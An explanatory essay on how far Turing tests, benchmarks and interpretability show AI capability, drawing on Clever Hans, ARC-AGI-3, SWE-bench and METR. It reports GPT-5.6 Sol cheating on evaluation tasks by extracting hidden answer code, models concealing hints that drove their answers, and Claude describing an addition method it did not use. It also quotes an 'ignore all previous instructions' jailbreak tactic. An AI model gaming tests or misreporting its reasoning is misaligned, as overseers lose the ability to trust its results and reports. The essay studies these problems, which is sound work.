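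Interrogators told the man from the woman in 16 of 37 games (43%), about what guessing would give. They told the person from the computer in 36 of 37. (One sentence in the paper swaps these scores, but the abstract and the statistics match the scores given here.) Turing's standard was that the computer should fool interrogators as often as the man does, so GPT-4-Turbo would have had to fool about 21 of them, and it fooled one.

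| | Jones and Bergen | Temtsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B, later GPT-5 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Character in the prompt | Introverted young person who uses slang | Canterbury student who writes formally but makes frequent errors |
| Time | Up to 5 minutes, later exactly 15 | No limit, 14 minutes on average |
| Setting | Online | Two rooms at a university |
| Games per interrogator | Four, or two in the longer test | One |
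| Interrogators who found the person | 27% to 44% with the persona | 97% |

Short time limits probably aren't the main reason for the earlier passes, though Temtsin and colleagues suggest they may explain them. They found no significant effect of a game's length on whether the verdict was right, and the models in Jones and Bergen's longer test still won more than half their games in 15 minutes, about the average length of a Canterbury game. Temtsin and colleagues reply that the models' margin was narrower at 15 minutes than at five, but for GPT that comparison involves two different models. LLaMa's win rate did fall from 65% to 56% among Prolific participants, but with about 150 games in each test, the drop could easily be due to chance.

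The choice of model probably matters more. GPT-4-Turbo belongs to an older generation than GPT-4.5, and interrogators have also identified related models as machines. They identified GPT-4o in nearly four out of five games when it had no persona, and Temtsin and colleagues cite a small test by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. Older models can still do well with a good prompt in an easier format. When Jones, Bergen and others had interrogators talk to one witness at a time, 77% judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human.

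The Canterbury prompt may have hurt the model's performance. It specified formal language with frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination for a student chatting online. It had the model claim to attend the interrogator's own university, where a question about a café or a lecturer could expose it. It also included an instruction to pause before answering, as if thinking and typing. A language model can't delay its own replies, so unless the software added a delay, their speed may have revealed that they came from a machine.

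Testing newer models with the slangy persona in the Canterbury rooms could separate these explanations, but neither team reports doing so. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models because progress has been incremental. That is hard to accept, since Jones and Bergen had tested newer models and got different results, and GPT-5 was a year old when the revised paper came out. Under the man-and-woman benchmark, a machine must fool interrogators about 57% of the time. Jones and Bergen's three persona-prompted models would all have come close or passed, but the comparison is rough because different people played the two sets of games.

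### Finnish students and rock climbers

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finland than it had in the United States. Models learn from far less Finnish text than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Sociologists had also found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had trouble passing as majority Finns in a similar game.

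Thirty-six people completed the test, each acting as judge and respondent at the same time. A judge typed a question, the software sent it to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and the judge saw both answers together. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, so the model passed.

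Segersven and Henttonen got their persona from the model itself, by describing the experiment and asking it to suggest a prompt. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, and avoids lists and balanced arguments. This counts against Bergen's suggestion that models can't work out what would make them seem human, at least for newer models when asked directly. But the researchers also told the model roughly how long the human's answer was and had it match that length, which removed a clue that judges might have used.

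With only 36 verdicts, the test could have missed a moderate ability to spot the model. If the judges' true accuracy were 65%, a test of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time.

Finnish judges could have asked about more than language. Segersven and Henttonen cite a 2025 test with rock climbers, by Segersven and Ilkka Arminen, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. That test probably used an older model, so we can't conclude that climbers are harder to imitate than Finns. But it does show why a model that passes with one group of judges may fail with another, since climbers know what to ask each other about climbing. The UC San Diego undergraduates, who shared a campus with the human witnesses, were also harder to fool than the Prolific participants.

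*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) changed the format by having 17 people and 19 language models chat in mixed groups, with everyone acting as both judge and respondent. Participants still sometimes took models for people.

### What interrogators relied on

Turing imagined interrogators asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of their conversations. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50%. In 19% of games, they asked the witness directly whether it was human.

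Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Models are trained on many descriptions of falling in love, so they can easily produce one. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all its previous instructions. Dutens did something similar when he moved his queen like a knight to see what the Turk would do. In both cases the questioner does something unexpected that a person and a machine should handle differently. But few interrogators tried these tactics, and those who did may just have been better at the game.

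When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). The most accurate verdicts relied on how directly the witness handled questions, or on the witness not knowing something an AI would know. A model therefore has to hide knowledge to pass, much as Turing expected his machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

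In Finland, writing style misled the judges, although language had been the best way to catch an outsider in earlier games with human imitators. One judge asked what the respondents would tell their ten-year-old selves and took the answer with a missing comma and a colloquial verb form to be the human's, but the model had written it. In 23 rounds the judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or probed the known weaknesses of language models.

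Out-of-date expectations may explain some of these mistakes. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked 3,824 people to read a short story involving something like a lie or a misunderstanding, then two correct answers to a question about it, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Each participant made a single choice, picking out either the AI's answer or the human's. On a scale where 0 means guessing, people looking for the AI's answer scored 1.36 with GPT-4 and 0.77 with GPT-5, while people looking for the human's scored 1.10 and 0.27.

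GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and readers had learned to distrust long answers. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but many readers still relied on length. They made little use of GPT-5's heavier punctuation and rarer typing errors, which were better clues. Kasparov had a similar problem in 1997, when he judged Deep Blue by the habits of the chess programs he knew.

### What a pass establishes

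Interrogators may fail to tell a model from a person because the two write alike, or because the interrogators miss real differences. Zhao and colleagues found such differences. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated human answers from GPT-5's with 93% accuracy. GPT-5, as the judge, scored about 2 on the scale, far above the human readers. However, these readers could not ask questions, and nobody had told GPT-5 to write like a person.

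Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) come closer to a real Turing test in *Inverse Turing Bench*, because they gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. The original interrogators had correctly identified the human in 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, did so in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI text, in 89%.

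The persona also fooled language models acting as judges. Opus 4.6 was right in 96% of pairs when the AI had no persona and 59% when it had one, while GPTZero did about equally well in both cases. But GPTZero scored only 59% on ELIZA, which Opus 4.6 identified every time. GPTZero seems to recognize statistical patterns in text from language models rather than anything about minds or people. Hager and colleagues also warn that the best judges were released after the models they judged and may have been trained on text from them.

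GPT-4.5 passed against ordinary interrogators, but its conversations still contained plenty of evidence that a machine had written them. The pass still counts, because Turing's test measures what an average human interrogator can tell. But whether a model is "indistinguishable" from a human depends on who is judging.

Jones and Bergen now read the Turing test mainly as a test of how humanlike a system seems. Interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and an AI, and those ideas can be wrong. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude and they didn't think an AI would be. Jones and Bergen still count a pass as one piece of evidence about intelligence. They deny that tricks of style could explain it, since a model must seem more human than half the real people it competes with. This argument is weak because, if interrogators judge mostly by style,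 a trick of style can beat a real person, as the missing comma did in Finland.

Segersven and Henttonen think the test measures whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world, as judged by people with particular beliefs about AI. This view fits the evidence better than treating a pass as a general verdict on the machine, and it explains why the same game can produce different results in Christchurch, San Diego and Tampere. Temtsin and colleagues still want to use the test to measure machine intelligence, but say researchers must first run it properly. Their rooms and benchmark improve the test, but a stricter procedure doesn't stop interrogators from judging by slang and typing errors.

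Small tests can also make a pass look stronger than it is. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built to imitate a member of the research team, using ten years of that person's messages. The person's friends and colleagues acted as judges. They chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20 games, and the system over a friend doing an impression in 7 of 10. Neither result differs significantly from guessing, but 13 of 20 is also what we might expect if judges could usually spot the real person. The rules also assigned a topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and barred the personal questions that friends would naturally ask.

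In all these tests the researchers connected the AI witness themselves, so no hidden person was writing its replies. They had less control over the human witnesses. Temtsin and colleagues complain that nobody knows what is going on around the players in online tests. A Prolific participant at home could have copied answers from a chatbot, leaving the interrogator to choose between two machines, although five minutes of short messages allows little time for this.

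## What does a good test score show about an AI system's capability?

A judge in a Turing test decides which witness seems human, but most tests of AI systems count correct answers. A high score is good evidence of a capability only if a system without that capability would have scored badly. Psychologists learned to check for this after studying Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' body language.

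### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching a horse called Hans, then showed him to visitors every day in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, moving his head or walking over to an object. He seemed able to add, read, spell and recognize musical notes, and he answered correctly even when von Osten was away and somebody else asked the questions.

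In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, investigated whether von Osten was using tricks. They found none. Many people took their report to mean that Hans could think, though the men had not asked that question.

Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans more closely. As he explains in *Clever Hans* (1907), he asked the same kinds of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. To test arithmetic, for example, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so each man knew only his own. They asked Hans for the sum, then repeated the problem when both knew the total.

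| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Nobody knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% right (42 tests) | 8% right (49 tests) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

Pfungst reports that, overall, Hans got 90 to 100% right when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when nobody did, which was no better than luck. Hans did better in one series, naming the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper was there and happened to know those four answers.

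Pfungst next used blinders to find out how the answers reached the horse. Hans got 6% right when the blinders hid the questioner and 89% when the questioner stepped into view. Popular accounts sometimes merge the two experiments. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, for instance, gives 89% as the score when von Osten knew the answer and 6% as the score when he didn't.

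The cue was a tiny, unconscious movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst noticed the movement in von Osten before he noticed it in himself, and one visitor who had learned what to look for still couldn't see it.

Unlike Maelzel, von Osten took no fee and let other people work with Hans alone. When Hans failed the first blinder tests, von Osten was so astonished and angry that Stumpf expected him to give up his theory. By the next day he believed in Hans as firmly as ever, and he later forbade further experiments. Pfungst thought von Osten had deceived himself, whereas Kempelen and Maelzel knew who was playing the Turk's chess and designed the show to hide him. The first investigators had concentrated on von Osten's honesty, but an honest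 exhibitor can still be wrong about the source of the behavior.

Pfungst's method of keeping the questioner ignorant of the answer would not have exposed the Turk, which passed a similar test in every full game. Nobody knew the opponent's next move in advance, but the Turk still answered it well because a person hidden inside could follow the board and choose the reply. The method rules out help from the questioner, but not from someone else, such as a keeper in the yard or a man in the cabinet.

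Hans did have an unusual ability. He could see movements that a circus manager had missed. His answers just weren't evidence of arithmetic.

### The software around the model

An AI system that plays a game or repairs a program needs a harness, the software that gives the model its task, manages its memory and carries out its actions. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

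ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) run by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and the rules by trying things out. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, which is the median for each level among the people who completed it. Although people can solve all the games, OpenAI estimated from game logs that the average human tester scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

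ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for OpenAI's newest model under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue.

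| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. Many reports compared this with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made this comparison. In the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement in a short time.

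The adapter let Astra keep the reasoning it had already done, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter supplied solutions. Both scores are therefore genuine. The 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies, and the 99.9% is a better guide to what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it.

ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a path, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the human testers had no such tools. It doesn't claim that even a score of 99.9% shows general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

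### Problems the model had seen before

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and writes a change. Hidden tests check that the change fixes the problem and breaks nothing else. The model gets credit only if the change passes all of them.

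OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the test, partly because models had seen some of the answers. The projects and their repairs are public, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce exact details of the original repair or problem description for some problems. Given only a problem's identification code, Gemini recalled the corrected line of code and where it belonged.

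Exposure was probably part of the reason that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, included the fact that the project had added a setting with this name in a later version.

A good test score doesn't show whether a system has a skill or remembers the answers, just as the Turk's audiences couldn't tell whether it had mastered chess or was playing a memorized endgame. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we give a model a 50% chance of being able to solve a certain kind of problem, and that a model with the skill would solve a given example 90% of the time. If a model without the skill that had never seen the answer would succeed only 5% of the time, a success raises our estimate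 to about 95%. If a model without the skill that had seen the answer would succeed 80% of the time, a success raises our estimate only to about 53%.

OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen before, but it doesn't say how much of their scores this explains. A model might have solved some of those problems even if it had not seen them.

The audit also found faults that could make scores too low. Engineers examined 138 problems that an older OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected repairs that worked. In one case, the description covered one bug but the tests checked three.

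An audit found about 82 faulty problems among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. A perfect programmer who failed only those would score about 84%, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%. The estimate is rough, because a lucky guess can solve some faulty problems and the 362 unaudited problems may contain more faults. But it suggests that the top models had little room left to raise their scores by getting better at programming. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

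### Deciding what counts as success

The research group METR summarizes a model's ability to carry out long tasks with its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model would complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day and recording how consistently it finishes each one. The length is how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

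When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same harness. METR defines cheating as any attempt to do better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
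|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, so in practice the remaining data give no useful upper limit.

The way we score cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if we ignore those attempts.

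Each rule depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the data. Treating cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, but it may have cheated on a task it could do. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated assumes it would otherwise have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for solving a problem when it only found the answer.

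Pfungst had a similar difficulty because the blinders von Osten had made for Hans were too small. In 39 of 108 tests, Pfungst could not decide whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans got 72% of those right. If Pfungst had counted them as tests in which the questioner was hidden, Hans would have seemed to get about half his answers right without seeing the questioner. Pfungst kept them separate and used bigger blinders.

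METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. Some of that evidence came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

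### When a test hides an ability

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what somebody is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar of her language. Hans performed well without the competence that people credited him with. A test can also make a competent system perform badly.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 seems to have understated its ability. OpenAI was puzzled that a model which had solved an old open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game scored only 7.8% on small puzzle games. It examined the attempts and found that the harness, the software connecting the model to the games, was discarding the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game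 again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest parts of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI then ran the public games with the reasoning preserved and with compaction instead of the cuts. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was defending its own product, but ARC Prize later found a large effect from the same two features when it tested Astra.

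It isn't obvious which version of the test is fairer. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and that a shared interface allows a consistent comparison between companies. It plans to report results from both harnesses. OpenAI wants tests to match the way people use its models. The human baseline strengthens its case, because the human players weren't made to forget their plans after every move. But letting a model write programs to play the games gives it help that the human players didn't have.

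People can also misjudge a model by asking what the same mistake would mean in a person. If a student handed in a fine proof but couldn't count the letters in a word, we would suspect that somebody else had written the proof. A language model can write the proof itself and still miscount the letters, partly because it receives text in chunks that often contain several letters. People who can do a hard task can usually do the easier tasks related to it, but a model's abilities may be distributed differently. So a silly error is weaker evidence against a model's other abilities than it would be against a student's.

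People can also use the idea of hidden competence to excuse any failure, as von Osten often did with his horse Hans. When Hans kept answering that two times two was five, von Osten said he was being stubborn. When Hans failed with Latin script, von Osten said it had confused him and would put him out of sorts for weeks. Pfungst thought that if von Osten had asked for the logarithm of 1000, Hans would have surprised him with the right answer, even though von Osten had never taught it to him.

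Such an excuse can be tested by changing only the supposed cause of the failure. Somebody could have said that Hans failed in blinders because he disliked them. Pfungst kept the blinders on, had the questioner step into view, and got 89% correct answers, so discomfort was not the reason. OpenAI's explanation passes a similar test, since the model and the games were the same and the preserved reasoning was the model's own. If the new harness had included hints about the rules, the higher score would have shown much less. Prompts also need checking for hints. Instructions to act like a shy teenager doubled GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, but they didn't tell it what to answer.

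### Is behavior enough?

In February 2026 Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, argued that present language models already have general intelligence. They started from a common definition of it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. (One of the four, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.)

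They argue that we should judge machines as we judge each other. We don't look inside people's heads to check that they understand, but "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. Erika Johnson's account of the comment for their university describes three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries. They say that the leading models meet the first two levels, and that few humans meet the third.

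They also reject several conditions as stricter than what we ask of people. A general intelligence need not be perfect, since people have false memories too. It need not have a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not diminish his intelligence. It need not set its own goals, since an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent.

The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, objected that if general intelligence means doing almost everything cognitive that humans do, it seems inconsistent to call critics biased for pointing to things that humans do with their bodies. One could reply that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, but that reply depends heavily on what counts as cognitive.

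Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*, and Marcus published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that general intelligence originally meant flexible, reliable competence in a wide range of environments, and that high benchmark scores don't establish it because companies can train their models for the tests. They also point out that different processes can produce the same behavior. Pigeons, for example, have learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even new ones, without being able to reason flexibly. They cite a study in which language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did, but stayed confident when the evidence was thin and people became cautious.

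Much of this evidence is itself behavioral. Researchers gave models harder cases and found that they stayed confident even when they had little evidence. If passing a test leaves the probability that a model has an ability unchanged, failing it must too, so we can't treat failure as evidence against the ability while dismissing success as uninformative. Marcus and his co-authors are therefore more convincing when they ask for better behavioral tests than when they say that similar behavior provides no insight into what lies behind it.

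Marcus and his co-authors ask for success in unfamiliar situations. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, made a related objection. He argued that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to make this difficult by using games that players have to figure out for themselves. Astra's results are therefore strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules, though they don't show that it pursues lasting goals of its own, which Marcus and his co-authors also require.

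Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to comparing people and language models as if both were black boxes. He argues that we don't fully know how human minds work, so we have no rival explanation for what people do. But we know that engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and he thinks this explains their behavior without assuming that they understand. He would change his mind if a system's known mechanism could not fully explain its behavior.

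It is hard to see what could meet that condition. Deep Blue could play chess better than Kasparov even though its program fully accounted for its moves. If we understood every cell in a human brain, we would not conclude that its owner couldn't think. Knowing that a model learned by predicting text doesn't tell us what it had to learn to predict well. Vannacci's argument has very little force on questions of capability, though it may have some on questions of understanding.

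The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, made a better case for looking beyond behavior. Like Block, he used a huge table of stored replies to argue that right answers alone can't be enough to show intelligence. He said we credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they are human and probably produce their answers the way we do. Similarly, a quick look is normally enough to tell that a pear is real, but not if we know somebody has been making convincing imitations.

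Maudlin is right that what we know about a system's origin should affect how we read its behavior. The Turk's spectators needed to remember that they were watching a showman. But background knowledge doesn't always count against the machine, since we also know that no computer could hold a table of replies to every possible conversation. Maudlin answered, much as Block had, that he was making a conceptual point about what intelligence is. That point doesn't settle how strongly behavior counts as evidence of intelligence.

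Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, blames the *Nature* comment's conclusion on functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what its states do and not by what it is made of. But functionalists can insist that the right behavior isn't sufficient unless the right processes take place between the question and the answer. In that case, they too would want to know how the system works.

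The disagreement looks less like a standoff when we ask what evidence each side would accept:

| | What would count as evidence of general intelligence |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Good conversation and expert performance across many fields, with more depth than a superficial imitation |
| Marcus and his co-authors | Reliable performance in new conditions, sound judgment under uncertainty, and lasting goals pursued without human support |
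| Vannacci | Behavior that the system's known mechanism cannot fully account for |
| Maudlin | Good reason to think that the system produces its answers in a way relevantly similar to ours |

Better tests could settle much of the dispute between Chen's group and Marcus's, because both groups name things that a system could be observed doing or failing to do. Maudlin, however, needs to know about the process that produces the behavior. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates behavioral evidence from evidence about what information a model holds internally and whether the model uses it. It treats experiments in which researchers change a model's internal workings and observe the effect as the strongest support for claims about the model's thinking, but finds that such experiments are scarce and that nearly all the evidence so far is behavioral.

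## Does looking inside the system settle the question?

Kempelen let the Turk's spectators look inside, and many of them ended up further from the truth than if he had kept the doors shut. Looking inside can show how a system produces its answers, but only if the inspection is good.

### When can we trust an inspection?

The exhibitor defeated his audience's inspection in three ways, and each suggests a condition that a trustworthy inspection should meet:

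- The inspector sees the mechanism working. Maelzel showed his wheels only at rest, as Willis complained.
- The inspector decides what to open, and when. The exhibitor opened the doors himself, in an order that gave the operator time to change places.
- Somebody shows that the parts on view cause the output. Spectators saw wheels, heard wheels and then saw the arm move, but nobody jammed the wheels to find out whether the arm would stop.

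Dr Mitchell met all of these conditions once the Turk was his and he could work the arm himself.

A language model's developers can record every number it computes while it answers a question, stop it halfway, and run it again with one number changed. This makes it seem much easier to inspect than the Turk, but the developers can't interpret the numbers. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post by Anthropic researchers, explains that a model learns its own strategies from training data and that its developers find these strategies "inscrutable".

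Interpretability research tries to find out which computations inside a trained model produce its outputs. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the next layer works on. A typical study has two stages:

1. Researchers train a small program, called a probe, to work out some fact from the activations alone, such as whether a sentence is in French. If the probe is right about new sentences, the activations contain that information.
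2. They change the activations so that the probe would give a different answer, let the model carry on, and check whether its output changes to match.

The first stage can mislead on its own, because a model may contain information it never uses, just as the Turk contained wheels that drove nothing.

### A board inside a language model

The best-known example uses the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. When a move traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, the trapped discs change color. A single move can flip many discs, so knowing which moves are legal requires keeping close track of the board.

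Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to name a legal next move about 99.99% of the time. It had not simply memorized games. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, the model did almost as well on those games.

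The researchers used probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate of about 2%. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained copy of the model, so most of the information came from training. They then edited the activations to flip a disc on this internal board, and the model predicted moves that were legal for the edited board. This worked even for positions that could never arise in a real game.

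The Turk's operator also kept a second chessboard hidden inside the cabinet. If a spectator had reached in and moved one of its pieces, the Turk would have responded to the altered position. The spectator would have learned more about the source of the Turk's moves this way than by looking through the cabinet's open doors.

Li's simplest probes did badly at detecting whether discs were black or white. A follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that simple probes work well when trained to detect whether a disc is "mine" or "yours". An inspector who finds nothing may have looked for the wrong thing, as Windisch did when he searched the Turk's cabinet for a child.

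Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board, so the result doesn't depend on one network. But it does depend on the game, because researchers knew exactly what an Othello board looks like before they searched for it. Nobody has a similar list of what a chatbot might represent.

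Othello-GPT's training also limits what the result shows about its ability. It learned from games in which every legal move was equally likely, so it can follow a game without having learned how to win.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When it added 36 and 59, it worked along two paths at once:

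1. One path estimated the size of the answer. It treated the problem as roughly 36 plus roughly 60 and arrived at something near 92.
2. The other path found only the last digit. One component responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favors answers that end in 5.
3. Later layers combined the two. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The model had not used this schoolbook method. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and separately learned to add by whatever method gave the right answers.

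A spectator who saw only the answers could not have told the two methods apart, and even mistakes might not have revealed the difference. If the model's estimate were off by more than five, its answer would have the right last digit but be off by ten. It could then give 85 instead of 95, as would a child who forgot to carry the 1.

*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, describes a weakness in the tracing. The researchers trace the steps in a more readable "replacement model", which they train to imitate parts of the original, much as Racknitz studied the Turk by building his own. The replica can make errors that the original doesn't, so they also suppress components of the original model to see whether its answer changes as predicted. Even so, they reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

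### Does the chain of thought give the real reasons?

Visitors asked the Turk how it worked, and it spelled out an answer on its letterboard. Users of current models can read a model's chain of thought, which is more elaborate but is still output from the system rather than a view of its mechanism. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if the steps it sets out are the ones that led to the answer.

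In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

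Other researchers edit the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same whatever they change, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could often reach the right answer despite such changes.

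Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without them, by asking whether X was greater than Y and, separately, whether Y was greater than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions, with plausible reasons each time, even though the two answers could not both be right. GPT-4o-mini did this systematically for about 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned before answering, did so for only 0.04%.

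The same Claude model therefore looks almost perfectly faithful in one experiment and mostly unfaithful in another. One counts how often a model contradicts itself over ordinary questions, and the other tests whether it mentions an influence that the researchers know was there. A model might seldom be swayed by a bad influence and still not mention it when it is. *Lie to Me* also reports evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single percentage can't describe a model's faithfulness.

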